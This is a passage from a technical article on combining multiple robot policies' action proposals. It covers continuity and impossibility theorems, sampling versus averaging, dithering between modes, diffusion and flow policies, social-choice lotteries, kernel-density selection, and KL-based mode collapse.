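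Other sensible requirements also conflict with continuity on the circle. Samaga (2018), in *On the homotopy type of choice spaces*, considers rules that must return any point chosen by more than half of the members. With three or more members, no such rule is continuous on a circle, even if it may treat members unequally. Chèze considers the requirement that when one member adopts another's proposal, the result moves closer to that proposal, or stays there if it already matches. No continuous rule always meets this requirement for three or more members on a circle or sphere.

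### Which action spaces allow a continuous rule

Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, showed that a connected space has continuous, anonymous and unanimous rules for every number of members if and only if the space is contractible. A space X is contractible if it can shrink to a point within itself. Formally, there is a point x₀ in X and a continuous function θ(x, t), with values in X and t running from 0 to 1, such that θ(x, 0) = x and θ(x, 1) = x₀ for every x. Points that start close together stay close at any given moment as they move to x₀. In a convex set they can move in straight lines, with θ(x, t) = (1 − t)x + tx₀. A circle cannot shrink to a point within itself without tearing. The theorem assumes that the space can be built from simple pieces such as points, line segments and discs, as ordinary action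 spaces can.

Lauwers's proof also shows how to build a rule on a contractible space. The rule takes the mean, which may fall outside the space, and then applies a continuous map that moves outside points into the space and leaves all other points unchanged. For example, suppose robots propose positions in a room with a wall jutting out from one side. If the mean position is inside the wall, the map can push it out towards the wall's free end. The result is always an allowed position, but it may be worse than every proposal.

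If the obstacle is a free-standing round pillar, any continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule for combining positions will sometimes choose one inside the pillar. This is because a loop around the pillar can't shrink to a point without crossing it, so the allowed positions aren't contractible. Moving the mean out of the pillar to the nearest point on its edge doesn't help, because the result jumps when the mean crosses the centre.

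Headings form a circle, so the theorem rules out a continuous rule for combining them if the robot can face any way. If no member ever proposes driving straight back, the remaining headings form an open arc, and the mean of the angles is continuous. But excluding only that one direction helps little in practice, because 179° and −179° still average to 0°, which is straight ahead. The excluded range must be wide enough to keep proposals well away from the point where the angle jumps from 180° to −180°.

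A gripper that can rotate fully about one axis has the same problem as a heading. Its orientations in three dimensions form a closed, bounded space without an edge, and Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites use the fact that no smooth space of this kind is contractible unless it consists of isolated points. Better coordinates can't remove this obstruction, but joint limits may, for example by restricting a wrist to less than a full turn.

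### Two separate safe ranges

The car's two intervals of safe steering angles can't shrink together to a single point, because some points would have to cross the gap. A continuous rule can still exist, because the theorem Lauwers states is for connected spaces. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites give the general version, which requires only that each connected piece be contractible by itself, as both intervals are. Fang's *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) adds a stronger result by Shmuel Weinberger for spaces built from finitely many pieces. If a rule exists for even one group size of two or more, every connected piece must be contractible.

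A suitable rule for the car is "if divided, go left". If any member proposes a left swerve, the rule averages the left proposals and ignores the others. If all members propose right, it averages all of them. The action is then −0.60 for both the small group and the larger one. The rule gives up only mirror symmetry. It is anonymous and unanimous, and it is continuous because a small change can't move a safe proposal across the blocked range, so the same members stay on the left.

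Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites apply the same idea to a finite list of options. They number the options and pick the highest-numbered one that anyone proposed. They doubt that this rule is of much interest for social choice, and voters might well object to it. That objection doesn't apply to a car that always passes on the left when both sides are equally good.

A more practical drawback is that one member out of a hundred can send the car left. Following the majority, and going left only in a tie, avoids this. This rule is also continuous as long as every proposal is safe, because small changes to the proposals don't alter how many are on each side.

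Fang also has a version for even groups that stays continuous when members propose blocked angles. It adds a fixed extra vote before taking the median. With the extra vote at −1, the median is always one of the members' proposals, and an even split goes left. An extra vote at 0 would send the small steering group into the obstacle.

### Is continuity worth having?

Lauwers calls the demand for continuity controversial. The argument for it is that small errors in reporting or observing what the members want shouldn't greatly change a rule's result. But continuity depends on which options count as close, and if every option counts as separate from the others, every rule is continuous. In control, closeness has a physical meaning. If a change of 0.01 in one proposal switches the command from −0.6 to +0.6, the steering must move through 60% of its range. This causes high jerk (the rate at which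 acceleration changes), and the wheels pass through the blocked angles on the way.

One jump well before the obstacle may do no harm, but repeated jumps can. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle to steer past an obstacle. The policy steered left when the vehicle was left of the centre line and right when it was right of it. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1 added, vehicles that started 0.15 to either side of the line got past, but one that started on it crashed. Near the line, noise can make the vehicle appear to be on the wrong side, so the commands keep reversing and largely cancel out, and the vehicle drives straight on even if no single command was a compromise.

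Making the controller continuous doesn't solve this. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) restates the standard result that, in a bounded region with obstacles, no smooth control law can bring a system to its target from every starting point. The starting points from which it fails often cover zero area, but *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) notes that arbitrarily small disturbances can turn them into a region of positive size.

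De Priester and colleagues add memory instead. They train one policy for each side, on regions that overlap around the centre line, and the controller keeps using the current policy until the vehicle leaves that policy's region. If the overlap is wide enough for the noise, this memory, called hysteresis, prevents small errors from causing repeated switching. *Noise-Induced Navigation* deliberately adds noise to the motion, which helps the system leave points where it would otherwise get stuck.

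A rule with memory can also avoid the conclusion of the symmetry proof. If the rule stores which side it chose last, that memory is part of its input, so reflecting the input means reflecting the memory too. A rule that stays on its previous side can then be deterministic, anonymous and mirror-symmetric without steering to 0. It still needs a tie-break for the first decision, when there is no previous side.

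A jump that occurs only in rare situations may do little harm. The motion planner in *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* (Sevincel, 2026) uses coordinates whose first axis points from the start to the goal. The second axis must be perpendicular to the first, and no continuous rule can choose one for every direction. Sevincel's rule therefore jumps at some directions, but the new coordinates still raised the share of collision-free paths in unfamiliar scenes from 14.6% to 51.1%. Three methods of handling the remaining rotation each added less than a percentage point. The planner doesn't combine proposals, so this is only indirect evidence about aggregation rules.

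The table compares rules that choose a single real-valued action without using memory or information about the scene. The random rule picks each member's proposal with equal probability. Its entries for anonymity, mirror symmetry and continuity refer to these probabilities, because successive draws can jump between modes. The density rule executes the proposal with the most others close to it, so its output can jump when a proposal moves in or out of range. When two mirror-image modes tie, it also loses determinism, anonymity or mirror symmetry, depending on how it breaks the tie.

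| Rule | Deterministic | Anonymous | Mirror-symmetric | Continuous | Always executes a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random member | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its probabilities | Yes |
| Density rule | Depends on tie-break | Depends on tie-break | Depends on tie-break | No | Yes |
| Median, odd group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median with an extra vote at −1, even group | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

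## Sampling one proposal instead of averaging

A mixture gives each proposal aᵢ a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to one. It then picks one proposal at random, using the weights as probabilities, and executes it unchanged. With equal weights, the small steering group's car swerves left half the time and right half the time. Either swerve gets it safely past the obstacle, without favouring a side or a member of the group.

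### Averaging actions and averaging values

The average action has value Q(Σwᵢaᵢ), while sampling one proposal with probability wᵢ has expected value ΣwᵢQ(aᵢ). Averaging gives −10 for both steering groups, but sampling gives 1 for the small group and 0.9989 for the larger one.

A mixture's expected value is a weighted average of its members' values, so it always lies between the worst and the best, whatever the shape of Q. Averaging the actions can do worse than every member, as in the collision, or better than every member, as when two policies propose 0.50 and 0.80 and the best angle is 0.60.

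Sampling one proposal gives up the error reduction that averaging can provide. When there is one correct action, a randomly drawn proposal has an expected squared error equal to the mean squared error of all the proposals. This exceeds the squared error of their average by the variance of the proposals. If n policies make independent errors with mean zero and variance σ², the average has an expected squared error of σ²/n, while a single draw has σ² regardless of n. Averaging is at least as good in expectation as sampling wherever Q is concave over the range of the proposals.

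A mixture also executes a bad member's action unchanged whenever it samples that member. Suppose four policies propose 0.60 and a faulty one proposes 0. Their mean, 0.48, clears the obstacle with Q = 0.986. A mixture with equal weights crashes one time in five and has an expected value of −1.2. Sampling works best when every member is competent and they disagree because several different actions are good.

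### Drawing once or at every step

These limits apply to a single decision. They also apply to a whole run if one member is drawn at the start and used throughout, because the expected return is then the weighted average of the members' returns. Redrawing at every step produces a policy that no member follows, and it can do worse than all of them.

Suppose a vehicle is ten steps away from a wide obstacle. Each step moves it 0.6 m to the left or right, and it must be at least 3 m to one side when it arrives. One policy always goes left and the other always goes right, so each ends up 6 m to the side. If the vehicle picks one policy at the start and keeps to it, it always clears the obstacle.

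If the vehicle instead picks a new direction at each step, left or right with equal probability, it finishes 0.6 × (2R − 10) metres right of centre, where R is the number of the ten steps that go right. Seven steps right and three left give only 2.4 m, so it needs at least eight steps in the same direction. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 have eight or more steps to the right, and another 56 have eight or more to the left. The vehicle therefore clears the obstacle with probability 112/1,024, or about 11%, because left and right steps tend to cancel over time, much as the two proposals cancel in an average.

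Keeping each choice for several steps helps, but only a single choice is fully safe:

| Steps between draws | Draws in the run | Chance of clearing the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10.9% |

Faster control makes the problem worse. If the vehicle samples a proposal twice as often and moves 0.3 m each time, its chance of success falls to about 4%.

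The example assumes that the two policies disagree wherever the vehicle is. But once the vehicle has drifted well to the left, both may propose going left, and it then keeps going left whichever proposal is sampled. Dithering is most likely when the observation reveals little about the choice already made.

To gather training data, Januszewski and colleagues pick one of their ensemble's five actors at random and follow it for a whole episode, so that exploration stays coherent over time. For evaluation, they average all five actions instead. Executing the action with the highest estimated value gave similar results, so averaging did not visibly hurt performance on their simulated walking and hopping tasks.

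Switching between policies can hurt performance even when it isn't random. *SAC-MoE* (D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) trained two policies for a simulated vehicle, each under different driving dynamics. It then tested them in an environment where some regions had one set of dynamics and some had the other, with an oracle that always selected the policy trained for the current region. Over 200 runs, this combination earned less reward than one of the two policies alone. In the worst case, the vehicle got stuck at a boundary between regions, oscillating as the two policies pulled it in conflicting directions. Each policy's actions make sense as part of a longer plan, which the switching kept interrupting.

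In a racing simulation with three kinds of road surface, a similar switching controller crashed in every run. A single policy trained on only one surface per episode also crashed every time, which suggests that unfamiliar transitions between surfaces were part of the problem. The paper's own controller, which combines the outputs of several sub-networks using learned weights, crashed in 40% of runs. Its sub-networks are trained together with the component that sets the weights, so they can learn to work in combination, unlike policies that are trained separately.

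### How one network can represent a mixture

A mixture doesn't need an ensemble. Bishop's mixture density networks output the weights, centres and widths of several Gaussians:

p(a | s) = Σ wₖ N(a; μₖ, σₖ²).

To act, the program picks component k with probability wₖ and then draws an action near μₖ. The designer must choose the number of components in advance, which Chi and colleagues consider a drawback when the number of modes is unknown.

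Diffusion and flow policies avoid that choice. A flow policy learns to turn random noise into actions. During training, the program draws a noise value a₀ and a demonstrated action a₁ and interpolates between them to get x = (1 − τ)a₀ + τa₁, with τ from 0 to 1. From x, τ and the observation, the network learns to predict the direction a₁ − a₀. To act, the program starts from fresh noise at τ = 0 and follows the predicted directions until τ = 1.

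The training minimises squared error, the same criterion that produced the midpoint between two demonstrators. As Jia and colleagues explain, it again averages conflicting targets, but different starting noise can still lead to different actions. If half the demonstrations steer to −0.6 and half to +0.6, and the noise is standard normal, the ideal prediction is

v(x, τ) = [0.6 tanh(0.6τx / (1 − τ)²) − x] / (1 − τ).

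tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its argument. At τ = 0 the tanh term is zero, so every point moves toward the middle. As τ approaches 1, tanh approaches −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x. Noise below zero therefore ends at −0.6 and noise above zero at +0.6, so the network acts as an equal-weight mixture of these two values.

This works only if the sampler follows the directions in small enough steps. At τ = 0 the prediction is −x, so a single full step lands on x − x = 0, the compromise action, whatever the noise was. With two equal steps, the result is 0.6 tanh(0.6a₀), and about 64% of draws still hit the obstacle. With ten steps, only about 0.2% do. Cutting the number of steps to save time can therefore bring the averaging problem back.

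### Committing to one mode

In Chi and colleagues' task with the T-shaped block, Diffusion Policy went left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run. Two older methods, one of them a recurrent network with Gaussian-mixture outputs, favoured one side. A third, the Behavior Transformer, represented both sides but did not keep to either.

Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to predicting sequences. If a policy draws each action separately, consecutive actions can come from different modes, and the robot jitters between two valid routes. Diffusion Policy draws a whole sequence at once, so its actions are consistent with one another. Executing eight steps before replanning worked best on most of their tasks. Each replanning starts from new noise, however, so the design does not guarantee the consistency they observed across whole runs.

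*WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how sampling one proposal can fail. In a toy navigation task with two obstacles, half the demonstrations pass above each obstacle and half pass below. A network trained by regression drove straight into an obstacle, while an ordinary flow policy learned both routes and oscillated between them. The test is severe because the policy observes only its horizontal position, which doesn't indicate which route it is already on.

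Their remedy is to start from noise centred on the robot's previous actions, or on its earlier prediction of the next ones. The policy tends to stay in its current mode when there is little noise and can switch when there is more. Giving the network the action history as an extra input also made the policy commit to one mode, but every run then went above both obstacles or below both, and small errors pushed the robot off course.

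Kang and colleagues also tested policies that predict and execute one action at a time. On a simulated task in which two robot arms move objects, the ordinary flow policy's success rate fell from 23.3% with eight-step chunks to 1.3% with single actions. They attribute such losses to a lack of consistency between time steps, and their method recovered most of the lost performance. However, these policies turned noise into an action in a single step, which in the ideal case produces the average action whatever the noise. Random switching between modes may therefore not be the main cause of the drop.

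In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured jerk in the robot model π0.5, which predicted actions in chunks of 50 and executed ten from each. On ten simulated tabletop tasks, jerk averaged 0.195 between chunks and 0.094 within them. Some of the extra jerk between chunks may come from consecutive chunks that belong to different modes, and some from chunks that follow the same route from slightly different positions. The jerk figures don't separate the two.

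Nudging each new chunk towards the unused part of the previous one, while the policy was still turning noise into actions, reduced the jerk at chunk boundaries by 28%. The success rate was 95.7% with this change and 94.8% without it. Temporal ensembling gave much smoother motion still, with a jerk of 0.031, but only 82.7% of runs succeeded.

### Adding randomness only at decision points

Most moments in a task don't involve a choice between modes, so a policy that starts from pure noise every time does unnecessary work. Jia and colleagues' MARS policy starts instead from

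a₀ = (1 − w)h + wε,

where h is the robot's recent actions and ε is Gaussian noise. A small network predicts the weight w, between 0 and 1, from the current observation, separately for each component of the action. If w is near 1, MARS behaves like an ordinary flow policy. If w is near 0, it continues almost deterministically from what the robot was doing. In the navigation task with four routes, MARS kept its randomness for ambiguous points such as junctions.

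Without a diversity term, training would push w towards 0, because recent actions are usually closer to the correct action than noise is. Jia and colleagues therefore add one. For each training example, the program finds the 20 examples with the most similar recent actions and measures how much their next actions differ. If the starting points are less spread out than those next actions, the term penalises the network. The measure doesn't distinguish two separate modes from one broad one, so w may also rise where the demonstrations vary around a single mode.

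Another training term rewards accurate reconstruction of the demonstrated action, and MARS weakens it where w is high. To test why the weakening matters, Jia and colleagues added the term at full strength to an ordinary flow policy. Over 100 runs, the numbers taking the four routes were 20, 24, 29 and 24 without the term, and 10, 36, 40 and 4 with it.

The weight w also sets how many steps the policy takes from noise to action, from as few as one when w is near 0 to as many as ten when it is near 1. The policy therefore uses a single step, which takes the least computation, only when there is essentially one good action.

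On four real-robot tasks, each with two valid solutions, Jia and colleagues report that their method had a 16.67% higher average success rate than ordinary flow matching and cut computing time by 83.20%, from about 28 milliseconds to about 5. A deterministic policy took about 3 milliseconds but always used the same solution. The gain in success is less certain than the gain in speed, because each policy had only 10 or 20 trials per task.

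MARS learned faster even on a simulated cube-stacking task with a single strategy. After 100 passes through the data, it succeeded in 98% of trials, against 86% for the deterministic policy and 58% for flow matching. Jia and colleagues suggest that a little noise helps the network handle small variations between demonstrations. Starting from recent actions also makes the policy more likely to stay on its chosen route between junctions. At a junction, each new chunk still draws fresh noise, and nothing in the design prevents the policy from switching routes.

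### Random dictatorship

In social choice, the counterpart of the mixture is random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite option. If each voter is equally likely to be picked, the rule treats all voters and all options alike. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) motivates lotteries with the case of two voters who prefer different options, where no deterministic rule can treat both voters and both options alike. The fairness holds only before the draw, because the chosen voter then decides the outcome alone, possibly against the wishes of a large majority.

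Random dictatorship also gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences. The voter whose ballot is drawn gets their top choice, and the other ballots have no effect. Averaging can reward exaggeration. If an autopilot proposes 0.2 and the driver wants 0.6, the driver can propose 1.0 to make the average 0.6. This may be a problem when the parties have different goals, but not when the policies are trained on the same reward.

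In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn voters' rankings into probabilities for a finite list of options. He called a rule strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, and proved that every such rule is a random mixture of rules that either depend on only one voter's ranking or restrict the outcome to two fixed options. A corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein adds a mild requirement that an option have no chance of winning if every voter ranks the same alternative above it. With three or more options, only random mixtures of dictatorships then remain. The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, so it doesn't establish that drawing a proposal is the only strategy-proof rule for steering angles.

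The price is that random dictatorship ignores compromises, even popular ones. Suppose two voters value three options as follows:

| Option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| z | 0 | 1 |

A fair draw elects x or z and gives each voter an expected value of 0.5. Both would prefer a guaranteed y, but y can't win because neither voter ranks it first. Gibbard used cases like this to prove that if a strategy-proof rule never passes over a lottery that everyone would prefer, the same voter must always get their way. A mixture of policies has the same defect when the proposals are 0.50 and 0.80, because it never executes the better angle between them.

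Some lotteries do choose such compromises. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) describes two. In the Nash Lottery, voters rate the options, and the method picks the probabilities that maximise the sum of the logarithms of the voters' expected ratings. With the values above, it elects y for certain. In MaxParC, voters can approve a compromise on condition that enough others do too. The method then draws a ballot and elects whichever option approved on that ballot has the most approval overall.

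In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, average voter satisfaction was about 61% under both lotteries and 57% under random dictatorship, where 0% is a voter's least preferred option and 100% is their favourite. Several ordinary majority methods reached about 67%, but they give minorities no proportional share of power. To use either lottery, a robot would need every policy to rate each candidate action, not just propose one.

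## Choosing the action where proposals cluster

Unlike a mixture, a rule based on clusters can ignore a single faulty policy. The density rule, for example, executes the proposal that has the most other proposals close to it. Like a mixture, it only executes actions that a policy proposed, but it consistently chooses from the densest cluster instead of alternating among clusters.

### Bins, densities and distances from the centre

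Duell and Udluft tested three rules for extending majority voting from discrete to continuous actions, alongside the mean and the median.

Binning divides the range of each action component into equal bins and counts the proposals in each. The executed action is either the mean of the proposals in the fullest bin or the centre of that bin. With eight bins between −1 and 1, all three left proposals in the larger steering group fall between −0.75 and −0.50, and left wins by three to two. The mean of those proposals is −0.60, and the centre of the bin is −0.625. Using the centre violates unanimity, because the car steers to −0.625 even if every member proposes −0.60.

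The result also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. With nine bins, a boundary at about −0.556 separates −0.55 from the other left proposals, so the vote is tied at two each. With 32 bins, the left proposals land in three different bins while the two right proposals still share one, so right wins. The number of bins also grows quickly with the number of action components. Using ten bins for each of seven robot joints gives ten million bins in total, nearly all of them empty.

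The density rule has no boundaries. It gives each proposal aᵢ the score

dᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−|aᵢ − aⱼ|² / r²)

and executes the proposal with the highest score. The sum runs over all the proposals, including aᵢ itself, which contributes 1. A nearly identical proposal adds almost 1 and a distant one adds almost nothing, with r setting the scale. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation, and the function inside the sum is the kernel.

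The data-centre rule needs no such setting. It computes the mean of the proposals, drops the one farthest from it, and repeats until two are left. It then either averages those two or picks one at random. In the larger steering group, the mean is −0.116, so the rule drops 0.62 first. The mean of the rest is −0.30, so it drops 0.60 next. The three remaining proposals all steer left. Of these, −0.65 and −0.55 are equally far from the mean, and dropping either leaves a safe pair.

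Starting from the mean has drawbacks. The rule averages the last two proposals, so an ensemble with only two members drops neither and steers into the obstacle. The rule can also discard the larger cluster because one of its members is extreme. Suppose the proposals are −1.00, −0.40, −0.35, 0.40 and 0.42. The rule drops −1.00 first, which moves the mean to 0.0175, slightly right of centre. It then drops −0.40 and −0.35, leaving the two rightward proposals even though three of the five members proposed going left.

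### The turbine and the pole

Duell and Udluft tested ensembles on two simulated problems. In the pole swing-up, a controller applies a force of up to 15 newtons in either direction to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. In the gas turbine, one control setting trades off humming against emissions, while the other reduces humming but increases thermal stress, which can lower the reward later. For each problem they built 500 ensembles, taking one policy from each of 25 training runs at the same stage of training.

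All the turbine ensembles performed reliably. In the pole problem, far more ensembles than single policies reached a stable upright position. A few reached it late or remained unstable, but none failed to swing the pole up.

Duell and Udluft write that all the methods they tested, including the plain mean, gave comparable results. They plot only the density rule and give no figures for the others, so small differences may exist. The benefit seems to have come from pooling 25 policies rather than from the rule used to pool them. This would be expected if the policies disagreed mostly because of small training errors, which averaging handles well. That seems plausible here because, although the pole can start its swing to either side, its motion then largely determines which push will help.

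Their setting for r also makes the comparison hard to interpret. They scaled each action component to run from −1 to 1 and chose r = 0.001, so two proposals 0.003 apart add only about 0.0001 to each other's scores. Beyond a distance of about 0.006, standard double-precision arithmetic rounds the contribution away. All five members of the larger steering group would then tie at exactly 1, and the choice would depend on the order in which the program lists them. Duell and Udluft do not report how often their policies agreed closely enough for the rule to find real clusters.

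### Kernel width decides who counts as the majority

Wider kernels can change the winner. These are the scores of the five steering proposals at three widths:

| Proposal | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 4.34 |
| −0.60 | 1.00 | **2.56** | 4.39 |
| −0.55 | 1.00 | 2.15 | **4.43** |
| +0.60 | **1.37** | 1.96 | 4.09 |
| +0.62 | **1.37** | 1.96 | 4.07 |

At r = 0.1, the middle left proposal scores 1 + 2e^(−0.25) = 2.56, against 1.96 for either right proposal. At r = 0.02, the left proposals are too far apart to add much to one another's scores, and the two right proposals score highest, at 1 + e^(−1) = 1.37 each. The choice switches from left to right when r falls below about 0.055. Neither the car nor the obstacle gives a reason to prefer a width above or below that value, though both choices are safe in this example.

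A very wide kernel brings back some of the trouble with averaging. When r is much larger than the distances between proposals, exp(−d²/r²) is approximately 1 − d²/r², so the proposal with the smallest total squared distance from the others scores highest. This is always the proposal nearest the mean, which is why −0.55 scores highest at r = 2.

Choosing the action where proposals cluster can cause a crash if a faulty member proposes the middle. Suppose two members propose −0.6, two propose +0.6 and one proposes 0. With a narrow kernel, −0.6 and +0.6 each score higher than 0. Once the kernel width r exceeds about 0.58, the pairs on both sides add enough to the score of 0 that it wins, and the car hits the obstacle.

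### Peaks that nobody proposed

The density rule scores only the proposals. A program could instead search all possible actions for the one with the highest density, but that action may be a compromise action.

*Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017) gives the condition for the simplest case. The sum of two equally weighted Gaussian curves with standard deviation σ has a single peak, at the midpoint, exactly when their centres are at most 2σ apart. If the centres are at −m and +m, the curvature of the sum at 0 has the same sign as m² − σ². The midpoint is therefore a dip between two peaks when m is larger than σ, and the only peak otherwise.

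The kernel exp(−d²/r²) is a Gaussian with σ = r/√2, so two proposals merge into one peak once r reaches their separation divided by √2. The proposals in the small steering group are 1.2 apart, so they merge at r ≈ 0.85. A search of the whole density then returns 0 and the car crashes, while a rule that can only choose one of the proposals still returns −0.6 or +0.6. The search fails even before the peaks merge, because the peaks move towards each other as the kernel widens. At r = 0.82 there are still two peaks, but they lie at ±0.26, inside the blocked range.

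In two dimensions, a peak can appear in the middle while the others remain. Améndola and colleagues describe an example by J. J. Duistermaat with three equal Gaussians at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If each corner is at distance 1 from the centre and σ² = 0.53, the sum has four peaks, one for each corner and one in the centre. The corner peaks are slightly higher, so an exhaustive search would choose one of them, but a search that climbs uphill from the mean of the proposals would stop at the centre. At σ² = 0.55, the centre is the highest point, so even an exhaustive search would choose it. If the corners were three robots' proposed positions around a pillar, that point would be inside the pillar.

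Okahara and Kobayashi (2026), in *Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Components Have at Most Four Modes*, proved that a weighted sum of three Gaussians with the same covariance has at most four peaks, whatever the weights. A fourth peak can occur only if the centres form an acute triangle after the space is rescaled to make the Gaussians round. Restricting the choice to actual proposals avoids these extra peaks.

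### Picking the most typical of a hundred trajectories

The proposals can also come from a single stochastic policy. *KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) applies the density rule to Diffusion Policy, which normally generates one random trajectory and executes its first eight actions. KDPE instead generates 100 trajectories from different starting noise, estimates the density at the eighth action of each, and executes the trajectory whose eighth action has the highest density.

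Each of these actions combines a position, an orientation and a gripper opening, so the kernel needs a suitable distance for each part:

k = exp(−½[|Δt|²/σ²_pos + θ²/σ²_rot + Δg²/σ²_grip]), up to a constant factor.

Δt is the difference in position, Δg is the difference in gripper opening, and θ is the smallest angle that turns one orientation into the other. Using θ avoids the jump at 180° that makes numerical averages of angles unreliable. The three widths, 0.05, 0.25 and 1.0, determine how much each difference counts. Rosasco and colleagues chose them by examining trajectories in a viewer they had built.

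They tested the method on seven simulated tasks, three of which had both an expert and a mixed-skill set of demonstrations. Average success rates were as follows:

| Selection from the 100 trajectories | Convolutional network | Transformer network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.9% | 79.3% |
| Highest density at the eighth action | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| Lowest density at the eighth action | 71.6% | 71.3% |
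| Highest density over the whole trajectory | 84.2% | 78.6% |

Rosasco and colleagues did 100 runs for each combination of task and data, and repeated these three times for random selection. If the runs are independent, the standard error of each difference between random selection and the density rule is a little over one percentage point. The gain of 3.3 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain of 1.9 points could be.

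The most informative control was deliberately selecting the least typical trajectory. This lowered the success rate by more than 13 points with the convolutional network and 8 with the transformer, so unusual samples do tend to be worse. The effect was largest in a tool-hanging task that requires precision, where the convolutional network succeeded in 62% of runs with random selection, 76% with the density rule and 7% with the least typical sample.

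On a real arm, the density rule picked up a plush toy in 48 of 50 attempts, compared with 45 for random selection. In a cube-sorting task with several valid orders, it succeeded in 44 of 100 attempts, and random selection succeeded in 41. It made coffee in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for random selection. These differences are all small for the number of trials. The extra computation is modest, since generating 100 trajectories took 13 milliseconds longer than generating one, and scoring them took another 3 milliseconds.

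These results compare the density rule with sampling, not with averaging. Diffusion Policy can already keep two routes apart, so the improvement came from filtering out poor samples rather than from avoiding the midpoint between routes. Scoring whole trajectories instead of the eighth action alone brought no benefit, even though a trajectory can reach a typical eighth action by an unusual route. Rosasco and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions, since 100 samples are too few to estimate a density over entire trajectories.

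They also point out that rare samples are sometimes useful. If a robot has drifted into a situation that the demonstrations barely cover, an unusual trajectory may bring the robot back, but the density rule will discard it.

The rule also does not guarantee that the robot keeps to one route. Suppose a policy chooses left with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.45, and the two clusters are equally tight. In about 13% of batches of 100 samples, more go right than left, so the preferred side can change when the robot replans. Rosasco and colleagues observed smoother motion on the real robot with the density rule, which suggests that the robot reversed less often than under random selection.

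### Training a policy with a single peak

A designer can also build the choice of mode into training, by fitting a simple policy to a distribution with several peaks. Whether the policy settles on one peak or between them depends on the measure of fit. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, define them as follows, with p as the target distribution and q as the fitted one:

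forward KL: D(p‖q) = E_p[log p(a) − log q(a)]

reverse KL: D(q‖p) = E_q[log q(a) − log p(a)].

The forward version averages over the target's actions, so it heavily penalises a policy that gives a low probability to something the target does often. The reverse version averages over the policy's own actions, so it heavily penalises the policy for actions that are very unlikely under the target, but not for leaving out one of the target's modes.

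Suppose half the target's probability lies around −0.6 and half around +0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy must be a single Gaussian. Two candidates are a narrow one on the right-hand peak and a wide one with the same mean and variance as the target:

| Fitted policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.1 | 35.3 | 0.69 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.61 | 1.11 | 5.8 |

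The wide policy has lower forward KL but steers into the obstacle in about 38% of draws. The narrow policy and its mirror image on the left have lower reverse KL and almost never crash.

*CoDMD* (2026) includes a proof that if the peaks don't overlap, fitting one of them perfectly gives a reverse KL of −log w, where w is the share of the target's probability in that peak. For two equal peaks, this is −log ½, or 0.69. If the shares are unequal, fitting the heaviest peak gives the lowest reverse KL of these single-peak fits. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, fitting the heavier peak gives 0.51 and fitting the lighter one gives 0.92.

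Choosing the highest peak in the density can give a different answer from choosing the peak with the most probability. Suppose one peak has 60% of the probability and a standard deviation of 0.05, while the other has 40% and a standard deviation of 0.01. The lighter peak is more than three times as high, so a narrow density rule would select it. Fitting a Gaussian with adjustable width under reverse KL would select the heavier peak.

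In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) apply this contrast to learning from demonstrations. They show that ordinary behaviour cloning corresponds to minimising forward KL, and argue that in many tasks it is enough to imitate one of the expert's good choices. In their smallest test, an expert picks action a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or usually pick c with a small chance of a or b. Minimising forward KL yields the policy that usually picks c, because always picking a or always picking b gives the other action zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite. Minimising reverse KL yields a policy that always picks one of the expert's actions, unless the policy's randomness is high.

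The same thing happened on a small grid whose central square was undesirable. Ke and colleagues also tested continuous control, but the demonstrations in those tests had only one mode, so the results provide no evidence about choosing between modes.

Reverse KL is harder to estimate from demonstrations because it requires the expert's probability for whatever the learner does, including actions that appear nowhere in the data. Ke and colleagues note that an accurate estimate may require an exponentially large number of samples. Gradient training can also settle on the peak with less probability mass if it starts nearby.

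The contrast depends on the fitted policy being simple. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible enough policy can match the whole target under either criterion, so reverse KL alone doesn't force a policy to concentrate on one peak. It had that effect in the steering example because a single Gaussian can't cover both peaks without also covering the gap between them.

### Multiplying distributions with several peaks

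A density rule selects an action where many members' proposals cluster. Multiplying the members' distributions instead selects an action to which no member assigns a very low probability. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed combining models by multiplying their probabilities and renormalizing, so that an option that violates one model's constraint gets a low probability overall. The product of two Gaussians is centred on the precision-weighted average of their means, but when the distributions have several peaks, the product can be concentrated at a peak they share.

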